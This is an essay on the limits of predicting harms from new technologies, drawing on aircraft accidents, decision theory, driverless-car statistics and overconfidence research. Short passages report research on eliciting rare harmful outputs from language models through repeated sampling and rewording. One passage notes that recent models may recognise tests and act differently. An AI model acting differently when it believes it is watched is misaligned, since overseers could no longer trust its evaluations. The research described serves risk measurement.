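A good inspection would probably have prevented this accident, so "unavoidable" is too strong a word for it. Boeing had known for years that the glue was unreliable, and someone could have thought of testing a badly glued fuselage. But engineers wrongly expected a torn panel to flap open in plain sight, so they left the fuselage skin out of a special inspection programme for older aircraft and lost a check that might have exposed their mistake about cracks.

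### Normal accidents and careful organisations

Downer contrasts epistemic accidents with the "normal accidents" of Charles Perrow, another sociologist. Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves in the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then stuck, while another light indicated it had worked. Each fault was ordinary, but the combination confused the operators, and part of the reactor core melted.

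Perrow thought that accidents like this will eventually happen in any system that has both complex interaction and tight coupling. In a system with complex interaction, the parts affect one another in ways that operators neither expect nor easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another too quickly and rigidly for anyone to step in. A university has complex interaction but little coupling, because the physicists can carry on if the sociology department closes. An assembly line is tightly coupled, but people can easily see how each step affects the next.

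Normal accidents are largely another case of the problem of too many combinations, since the parts are familiar. Engineers therefore learned very little about valves from Three Mile Island, and that exact combination of failures may never recur. Aloha 243 was more instructive because it revealed a good deal about metal fatigue, and other 737s of the same age and design would probably have failed in the same way. Once investigators understood the cause, they could prevent similar accidents.

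Epistemic accidents are also more likely the further a design departs from past experience. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer asks how modern airliners can be so safe when tests and models alone could never guarantee such reliability. He attributes much of it to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from decades of crashes. They were reluctant to replace aluminium with composite materials, for example, because much of what they knew about how aircraft age would no longer have applied. A purchasing agent that gets a new language model every few months has no comparable history.

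Researchers on high-reliability organisations, many of them at Berkeley, replied to Perrow that good organisation can keep even complex, tightly coupled systems safe. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents. On a carrier, the crew regularly walk the deck in a line to look for loose objects, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can call one off. According to Downer, few critics deny that normal accidents can happen, and Perrow did not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the Challenger shuttle disaster among them. The two sides disagree mainly about how common normal accidents are.

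Careful organisation only partly protects against harms that nobody has thought of. Sailors on aircraft carriers look for loose bolts because they know a bolt can damage a jet engine. Still, people can get some protection against what they don't understand by acting on oddities before they can explain them. After the Aloha Airlines accident, inspectors found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 the airline owned. A more suspicious maintenance crew would have grounded those aircraft without any theory of how cracks join up. This approach would not have worked for CFCs, because they did exactly what their makers wanted for more than 40 years and there was nothing odd to notice.

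### From unknown theories to unknown harms

A few striking cases don't show that unforeseen harms are common, but an argument about science by the philosopher Kyle Stanford might help to show it. Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the correct theory. Stanford found that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, even though the evidence they already had supported those theories about as well. Darwin, for example, explained heredity by supposing that the parts of the body shed tiny particles that gather in the reproductive organs. It doesn't seem to have occurred to him that parents and children might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking alternatives too, at least to their most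 fundamental theories.

Analysts often argue that a product is safe by listing the ways it could hurt people and ruling them out one at a time. Bogdan's March 2026 essay *AI* applies Stanford's point to engineering and software. One of its examples is the Titanic, which could float with four compartments flooded. According to the essay, the designers had never imagined a long, glancing blow that would open one compartment after another.

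The Titanic also shows a limit of comparing safety plans to theories. Its designers may have overlooked one way the ship could flood, but they knew it would sink if too many compartments filled, whatever the cause. Similarly, the hospital's owner can keep a ten-day reserve against shortages without knowing what will cause them. A theory is false if any rival is true, but a safety plan can still work despite many omissions if the missing harms are small or resemble the ones on the list.

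Stanford could also draw on a fairly full record, since scientists have replaced nearly all the early theories of heredity. Nobody has a similar record for products. CFCs are famous because the harm they unexpectedly caused was so severe, but nobody writes histories of products that caused no unexpected harm. Without a count of those products, we cannot say how often such surprises happen.

In one respect the argument is stronger for harms than for theories. Heredity worked the same way in Darwin's day as it does now, but a technology can become harmful in new ways as people find new uses for it. This is good reason to doubt that any list of a new technology's harms is complete, though it gives very little idea of how bad the missing harms are.

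### A place in the calculation for "something else"

Decision theory normally assumes that a person has considered every possible state of the world, even if she is unsure which one is real. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) describes a 1998 proof by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini that standard models of this kind leave no room for unawareness. Yet a person can believe that she has overlooked something without being able to name it.

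In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers that the moth may eat the cactus or leave it alone, but not that it may eat native plants instead. They call this limited awareness, a term they use both for lapses of attention, like those in the fault-tree experiment, and for possibilities that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus as they had hoped, but some other predators imported to Australia had much worse results.

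One way to represent such harms is to add a catch-all outcome, meaning "none of the above", to the list of possible outcomes, as Karni and Vierø (2014) do in *Awareness of Unawareness*. Suppose the hospital's owner is choosing between the AI agent and a clerk, and can think of two outcomes, a full storeroom and a shortage. In this model, a state specifies what each choice would lead to, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Adding the catch-all makes 3 × 3 = 9. Five of these include the catch-all, such as the state in which the clerk would keep the storeroom full and the agent would bring about something the owner can't describe.

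Then she hears of a third outcome, a storeroom full of counterfeit drugs. The four complete states don't change, but the five with blanks split into more detailed ones. She now has 4 × 4 = 16 states, of which nine are complete and seven still contain a blank. In general, m known outcomes and n choices give (m + 1)ⁿ states, of which only mⁿ are complete, so some states will contain blanks however many outcomes she adds.

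She also has to revise her probabilities. In earlier work, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that a discovery should not change the odds between the old possibilities. If π₀ stands for her probabilities before the discovery and π₁ for those after it, *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the rule as

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

for any two events E and F that she already knew about. Suppose she thought that 90% of deliveries would be on time, 8% late and 2% wrong. She learns about counterfeits and gives them 10%. The other figures then shrink by a tenth, to 81%, 7.2% and 1.8%, and a late delivery is still four times as likely as a wrong one. The rule does not say whether 10% is a sensible figure for counterfeits.

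In that earlier model, people always believe that their current list is complete, however often they have been wrong before. An owner who adds a catch-all has already set aside some probability for outcomes she hasn't thought of. Suppose she assigns 81%, 7.2% and 1.8% to the outcomes on her list and 10% to "none of the above". When she learns of counterfeits, she can give them 4% out of the 10% and leave the three old figures unchanged. Or the discovery may alarm her so much that she raises the catch-all to 15%, which shrinks those three figures by a tenth again. Karni and Vierø allow for both reactions. Mapping a new coast left explorers less of the Earth to discover, whereas discovering the structure of DNA made biologists aware of how much more they did not know.

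Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule about odds has counterexamples, and it is easy to construct one for the hospital. Three suppliers raise their prices on the same day, and the owner, who can't think of an innocent reason, considers collusion nine times as likely as honest dealing. Then a pharmacist points out that a factory that supplies all three may have closed. The owner had not thought of this possibility, which makes honest dealing much more likely relative to collusion. When a new possibility changes what the old evidence means, the old odds should change too.

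They still think people can plan for discoveries. The owner can't predict what she will learn, but she can often recognize a situation where people learn of new possibilities, as with any technology a few months old.

### How likely and how bad

Choosing a probability for the catch-all is harder. The owner could use Kaplan and Garrick's lottery to find her own figure, by comparing her confidence that something unlisted will happen with her confidence of drawing a low-numbered coupon. But the figure would only measure her opinion, without showing that the opinion is sound.

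Some theorists decline to give unknown possibilities a probability. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a decision-maker who knows that her picture of causes and effects may be incomplete. She can't give each missing possibility a small probability, because she doesn't know what those possibilities are.

Experience is also a poor guide to harms that nobody has thought of, although people can sometimes use past records to estimate the chance of something new. Suppose the agent runs for a year without trouble. The owner should now think a harm that would show up within weeks is much less likely, but she has learned almost nothing about a slow one like ozone loss. To know how far to lower her estimate of the risk, she would have to know what sort of harm she was looking for.

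The value of the catch-all is just as hard to settle. Suppose that the agent saves the hospital $200,000 a year, and that the owner puts the yearly chance of "something else" at one in a thousand. If that harm would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $20,000 a year and the agent is worth having. If it would cost $2 billion, the expected loss is $2 million a year, far more than the agent saves. The owner has no evidence favoring either figure.

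In Karni and Vierø's theory, the value a decision-maker assigns to unknown outcomes reflects her attitude to the unknown. It is low if the unknown frightens her and high if it excites her. This may well describe how people choose, but two people with the same evidence and opposite temperaments would then make opposite decisions, and the theory gives no grounds for faulting either.

Unknown consequences can be good, so excitement about a new technology isn't always foolish. Steele and Stefánsson mention Iceland's first hydroelectric plant, built in 1904, when the main alternative was imported coal. Avoiding coal also turned out to be better for the climate, though this played no part in the decision.

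The clerk may also cause harms that nobody has foreseen. If these were as likely and as serious as the agent's, the two would cancel out, and the owner could decide by comparing the outcomes she knows about. She has some reason to think the agent's are worse, because hospitals have employed clerks for generations but have used purchasing agents for only a few months. She has no good way to tell how much worse.

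## Whether risk can be bounded without listing every scenario

People often predict a total correctly while knowing almost nothing about its parts, as Knight's fire insurer does. Chess is similar. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does. Yet it is easy to predict that the program will beat a club player. The Elo rating system even gives a figure, using only the difference D between the two players' ratings:

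expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a lead of 800 points should score about 99%, whatever moves either side chooses.

If technological risks work like this, the argument against knowing them in advance fails at its third step, the claim that nobody can set a trustworthy upper limit on harm without a complete list of scenarios. The hospital's owner could have a good idea of how much harm to expect from her purchasing agent, even while accepting that it has a trillion untested combinations and may do harm in ways nobody has thought of.

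However, people can use the same reasoning to reach opposite conclusions, and be very confident in them, without listing a single scenario. An optimist can argue that AI accidents will be like house fires, which are individually unpredictable but have a small and steady yearly total. A pessimist can argue that an AI far more capable than people, with aims that conflict with theirs, would get its way, and that nobody has to explain how, just as a chess fan can predict that a much stronger player will win without predicting the moves.

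Being able to predict some overall outcomes does not settle which outcome to predict for AI. That choice is easy in chess because everyone knows the program's goal and the ratings summarise thousands of games. Optimists and pessimists about AI both need a comparable record, and pessimists also need evidence about what goals the AI will have.

Evidence that a risk is low can come from long experience, forecasts based on smaller tests, the rate at which new kinds of problems appear, or a mathematical proof.

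### Millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of three, the cars would need

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

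That is the minimum, and it assumes the cars never kill anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would require recording (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would need even more miles because they would cause deaths less often. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to measure their rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of such cars before release.

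Ten years later, the cars have covered nearly the distance in that first calculation. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically sound comparison of deaths, and it does not list deaths separately.

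The evidence on serious injuries is much better. By Waymo's figures, its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less common. An independent study found a smaller reduction. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

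Nobody had to list every way a car can hit something to get these figures, which is a success for the insurer's approach. But most of the miles came from a commercial taxi service, so Waymo had to decide that the cars were safe enough before it had this record. It relied on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and describes the crash record as a later check on that process.

Using the record as a forecast also assumes that future miles will be like past ones. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) observe that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also pools the miles driven under all its software versions, because each version has too few on its own. Pooling is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the pooled figure can't show whether it is.

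A low overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026 the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars that might drive past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Waymo had said that it finished correcting the software in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't count as a crash, so cars with an excellent crash record can still be dangerous around school buses.

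Some failures could also affect the whole fleet at once. An insurer with 10,000 houses in one city can predict its losses from kitchen fires, but an earthquake would damage most of the houses on the same day. Driverless cars that share software could likewise fail together. Kalra and Paddock mention cyberattacks as a new source of serious crashes. Millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about that danger, because the relevant evidence is how many capable attackers have tried and failed.

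### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A company may test a chatbot on 1,000 queries before deploying it to answer a billion a day. If the test produces no dangerous answers, the rule of three gives only a weak upper limit on the rate of such answers. But the test wastes information, since it doesn't distinguish a query that would go wrong once in a thousand attempts from one that would never go wrong.

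In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. They used extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values. Hydrologists use it for a similar problem, estimating the height of a once-in-a-century flood from 30 years of high-water marks.

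Jones and colleagues first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score that only one query in n should exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

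Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting a bad answer, and the worst query has a one-in-10,000 chance. A tester who asked each query once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. For simplicity, the line here goes through only those two points.

| Number of queries | Chance of a bad answer to the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
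| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The first two chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the next two are about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a wider set of tests on the single worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low about twice as often.

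A forecast that is too low 34% of the time is cautious for a best guess, since an unbiased one would be too low half the time. But a ceiling should almost never be too low, so turning the forecast into one would require adding a generous margin. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. They also checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend to that scale, but the trend could stop being linear before then.

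Small chances of a bad answer add up across queries, so the worst query is not the only concern. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is about 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

Measuring elicitation probabilities is expensive, because a tester may need thousands of answers to one query to see a single bad one. To save computing time, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one particular sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a cheaper way to count all of them. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the altered model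 are harmful, and that the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to give each of them. Each then counts as only a thousandth of an answer, and the estimate for the original model is

(50 × 1/1,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

With this method, known as importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single answer can be misleading. They gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse such requests. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each one 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. They also had another model reword the requests without trying to trick the system, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude.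 In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%.

A tester therefore can't learn much from one phrasing of a request, but she may learn a lot from many. Angell and colleagues randomly selected 30% of 7,725 rewordings and used them to forecast the worst results among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Each original request had 25 rewordings, and a random division would normally put some of them in both groups, so the unseen queries were probably new versions of requests the researchers had already measured.

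Neither team had to list every dangerous query, so both avoided much of the counting problem. They still had to choose which behaviour to look for and have a way to recognise it in the answers. Angell's team used another AI model for this. If the hospital's agent did harm in a way that the judging model classified as normal business, the measured elicitation probability would be zero.

### Kinds of trouble seen only once

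We can also estimate how often something new will happen without saying what it will be. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised a method for this while breaking German codes during the Second World War, and biologists have since used it to estimate how many species they have yet to see.

Suppose that hospitals with purchasing agents have filed 2,000 incident reports between them. Someone sorts the reports into kinds, such as late deliveries and duplicate orders, and finds 60 kinds that appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is about

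N₁ / N = 60 / 2,000 = 3%,

where N₁ is the number of kinds seen once and N is the total number of reports.

Of the 2,000 reports, 60 have no others of the same kind, and only these would have been a surprise if they had arrived last. They make up 3% of the total, so if the next report comes from the same source as the earlier ones, it should have about a 3% chance of being a surprise.

This gives the owner a basis for estimating the probability of "something else", one of the two numbers she lacked for her catch-all outcome. It does not help her estimate the other, how bad that something would be, because the formula uses only counts. The estimate would be 3% whether the 60 one-off incidents were all trivial or had each killed a patient. She could look up how serious those 60 were and guess that the next new kind will be similar. But a disaster that occurs once in 100,000 reports will probably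 not be among them, and it could do more harm than all the others combined.

The 3% estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the reports. If all late deliveries count as one kind, fewer kinds will appear only once than if a delay from a misread date is counted separately from a delay from a misread address. If every report counts as its own kind, the estimated chance of something new is 100%. The estimate is useful only if the categories match differences the owner cares about.

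Incident reports also cover only harms that somebody has noticed. Refrigerator owners in 1950 could have filed thousands of reports about leaks and broken motors, and a Good–Turing estimate would have correctly given a low probability that the next report would describe a new kind of problem. But that estimate would not have accounted for damage to the ozone layer, which the owners had not noticed.

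### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover any number of combinations at once. The usual obstacle has been the labour of writing a large proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. A team led by the computer scientist Georges Gonthier spent six years doing this for a single result in algebra, the odd-order theorem, and finished in 2012. AI systems can now do much of this work in far less time.

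The owner still could not prove that her purchasing agent will never harm a patient. But she could place a small program between the agent and the suppliers. The program might block any order for an injectable drug unless a pharmacist has approved its product code. She could then prove, without testing the agent, that no order that gets through would break this rule, however strangely the agent behaves.

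The proof covers only what is in its specification, the exact statement of the rule. Suppose a supplier sells two strengths of heparin under one product code. The pharmacist approves the code with the usual strength in mind, the agent orders vials that are ten times as concentrated, and the program allows the order. The proof is still correct because the rule doesn't mention concentration. The owner can add concentration to the rule, but only once she has thought of the problem.

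Some specifications depend less on foresight than others. A proven limit of $50,000 a day caps what the hospital can spend through the agent, whether the cause is a bug, a fraud or something nobody has imagined. The limit works because all the money has to pass through one point that is easy to describe. There is no such point for harm to patients, which can come from an order that is wrong, late or missing, or from a correct order that a nurse misreads.

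Even a simple specification of a program can leave out something about the machine that runs it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a search program in the standard Java libraries that contained an undetected bug for nine years. The program looks up an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle, which it finds by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a proof that this method works, and it does when whole numbers have no upper limit. But Java's standard whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round and becomes negative, so the program failed on lists of more than about a billion items.

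In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of how likely other accidents are. They think AI should have both but currently lacks the guarantees. Developers train a model on data instead of designing each part, so they have no blueprint from which to derive guarantees. A proof about the program around an AI agent gives the owner a guarantee about that program, but not about the model inside.

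### When the argument for a low risk is wrong

A ceiling on risk is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that this is really the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

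Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only one chance in a thousand of a serious flaw. Suppose also that a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, again with a chance of one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

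Ord and colleagues had in mind the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the argument for that figure had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and a mistake in it had only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, the probability of a disaster arising this way would be 10⁻¹⁸. The collider could still be perfectly safe, but no one should be as sure of that as the 10⁻⁴⁰ figure implies.

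Most arguments probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time.

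An argument can fail in its background theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. If these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9% likely to be adequate, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance of being sound. A computer-checked proof can bring the last figure close to 100% but doesn't change the first two. To prevent the Aloha Airlines accident, Boeing's engineers needed a correct account of how cracks join up, not better arithmetic.

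An unreliable argument for a middling estimate could overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Ord and colleagues also respond to the objection that no evidence could ever be enough because every argument might be flawed. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If two arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. Independence is hard to get, though, since the programmers who wrote separate versions of a program made the same mistakes.

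A more awkward weakness is that the formula's result depends heavily on the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong, which nobody knows. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example drops from one in a million to about two in a billion, even without a second argument. The formula therefore gives good reason to distrust a tiny risk estimate, but it is a poor way to calculate a better one.

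Modest claims are much less vulnerable to a flawed test. After 3,000 clean test orders, the owner believes that her agent makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one order in 1,000. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that her test was badly flawed and the true rate is one in ten. That raises her figure only from 0.1% to about 0.11%. She can reasonably trust a ceiling of about one in 1,000, but not one in a billion, however careful the calculation. The higher ceiling may be enough for a technology whose worst failure would be a missed delivery, but it is far too high for one that could kill thousands of people at once.

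### When use differs from the test

The chance of a serious flaw in the test might be higher than one in a thousand, because people seldom use a system exactly as its testers did. Waymo's record, for example, comes from roads without snow. Jones and colleagues assume that queries in use come from the same mix as test queries, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new purposes for it. The Good–Turing estimate requires next year's incidents to come from the same source as last year's. Even a proof relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings, such as what a product code means.

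Statisticians can partly account for changes in how a technology is used by repeating their tests with cases drawn from recent use. This works well for gradual changes, such as a slow rise in orders for a new drug, but badly when someone is deliberately looking for harmful cases. If 99.99% of ordinary queries are harmless, an attacker will focus on the other 0.01%, so an upper bound on risk calculated for ordinary users will not apply to him.

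Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish with certainty how a model will behave elsewhere or interact with users and other systems. Recent models often classify a situation as a likely test and may then act differently, unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not an inspector is watching.

A good test result can also change how people use the system. After 3,000 orders for gloves and bandages without an error, the owner may decide that the pharmacist no longer needs to approve heparin orders.

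## Overconfidence and humility in predicting what a technology will do

An owner is more confident than her evidence justifies if she stops the pharmacist's checks on heparin because 3,000 orders for gloves and bandages went well. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, calls this epistemic arrogance. In the glossary to *The Black Swan* (2007), he defines people as arrogant if they think they know more than they do, and humble if they think they know less.

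It is more useful to define epistemic humility as giving the limits of one's knowledge their proper weight, which is sometimes small, than as having less confidence than the evidence warrants. Under the second definition, humility would be a mistake, just as overconfidence is. A doctor who doubted a diagnosis she had every reason to trust would count as humble, and her patient might go untreated. The standard test of whether someone gives those limits their proper weight is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. If someone gives each of 100 deliveries a 90% chance of arriving on time, about 90 of them should.

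Well-calibrated predictions can still be useless. If 3% of saline deliveries arrive late, someone who gives every delivery a 3% chance of being late is perfectly calibrated but won't learn which deliveries to worry about.

Critics who call a risk analysis arrogant may mean the analyst believes her list of harms is complete, like the students who gave too little weight to "other" in the fault-tree experiment. They may mean her range is too narrow, for example if she predicts two to four dangerous orders a year when the evidence fits anything from none to thirty. Or they may mean she trusts a method that leaves something out, such as a simulation in which the hospital's agent deals with only one supplier at a time. These faults need different remedies, because adding items to a list does not widen a range, and widening the simulation's range does not account for twelve suppliers' agents acting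 together.

### Methods that leave things out

*Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) calls predictive methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modelling "technologies of hubris". Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, criticises them on three grounds. Analysts concentrate on what they know, and their technical skill gives the false impression that they have covered everything. People who can't put an objection in technical terms are not heard. And analysts rarely revise their starting assumptions. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people normally encounter many at once. After a gas leak at an American-designed factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the chemical industry improved its internal procedures but developed no way to assess the risk of moving a technology to a country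 with a very different industrial culture.

Every method leaves something out, though, and some still work well. Climate modelling fits Jasanoff's argument poorly. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 old projections of global temperature with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observations, and the number rose to 14 when the researchers allowed for wrong guesses about emissions and other outside influences. An omission becomes a fault when people use the result as though it covered what was left out.

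Jasanoff wanted "technologies of humility" to complement predictive methods. She proposed that they focus on framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning, which means asking what a technology is for, whom it may harm, who gains from it, and how anyone could find these things out.

For the hospital, framing would mean asking whether the agent's purpose is to save money or to keep the wards supplied, since a test of one may miss failures of the other. Vulnerability depends on more than medical condition. A dialysis patient who lives two hours away and has no car is worse off after a cancelled session than one who lives across the street, and patients understand this better than the purchasing department does. When considering distribution, the owner would notice that the hospital gets the savings while the nurses spend longer opening the cheaper dressings. Learning from a failure is hard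 because people explain it differently. After a missed delivery, the software company may blame the supplier, the supplier may blame the agent, and the ward sister may blame whoever dismissed the old clerk.

These questions help people find omissions, but they don't produce an estimate or show when to stop asking. Jasanoff herself noted that openness can inflame a dispute and that people may join too late to change anything.

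### Ranges that are too narrow

In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported on students, most of them at Harvard Business School, who had estimated quantities such as the share of their classmates who preferred bourbon to Scotch. For each quantity, the students gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value. According to *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside. Alpert and Raiffa also asked one group for the lowest and highest possible values, and the true value fell outside those limits 47% of the time.

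Practice helped somewhat. Alpert and Raiffa showed other students their results and urged them to spread out their extreme values. In two groups of these students, the share of true values outside their 98% ranges dropped from 39% to 23%, when it should have been 2%.

Expertise does not necessarily reduce overconfidence. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the truth, it typically does so about half the time. They asked computing professionals and students at a Californian university about the computing industry and the university. On their own subject, people's best guesses were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, so experts' ranges missed the truth about as often as novices' did.

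Forecasters can be right on average and still underestimate how far off a single forecast may be. Between 2000 and 2018, companies' finance chiefs predicted an average yearly return of 5.0% on the American stock market, which matched the actual average, but the ranges they gave were far too narrow. Boutros, Graham and Harvey, in *Managerial Recalibrations*, found that finance chiefs widened their ranges after a miss and narrowed them after a hit. Widening after a miss is sensible, but narrowing after a single hit is risky, because even a range that is much too narrow will sometimes contain the actual return.

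A forecaster whose ranges are consistently too narrow can correct for this by widening them. Under a bell curve, the middle third of outcomes lies within 0.43 standard deviations of the average, and the middle half within 0.67. If her 50% ranges catch only a third of true values, she should make them 0.67/0.43 ≈ 1.56 times as wide. The same correction has a much larger effect on rare events. A threshold that she gave a 1% chance of being exceeded lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Once she widens the curve, it is only 2.33/1.56 ≈ 1.49 of the new standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it rises to about 7%.

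| Chance before the correction | Chance after the correction |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 40 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 850 |

Modest overconfidence about ordinary outcomes can make an estimate of a tiny risk worthless. The exact figures depend on the bell curve, which Taleb thinks badly understates extreme events. People who have read about overconfidence may also have widened their ranges already, so widening them further could overcorrect.

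Part of the overconfidence comes from the way researchers ask for estimates. Mandelkern, who co-wrote a critique of this research, points to an experiment in which people gave ranges they were 80% sure of, but the ranges contained the true answer only 39% of the time. When people were asked for the lower and upper limits separately, which ought to produce the same range, the figure rose to 57%, still well short of 80%. Haran developed another way of asking that reduced the overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it.

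Soll, Palley and colleagues suggest in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people know they lack knowledge but don't know how to account for it in their estimates, so their overconfidence need not come from arrogance. If so, telling the hospital's owner to be humble will help less than showing her how often her past ranges contained the actual result.

### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

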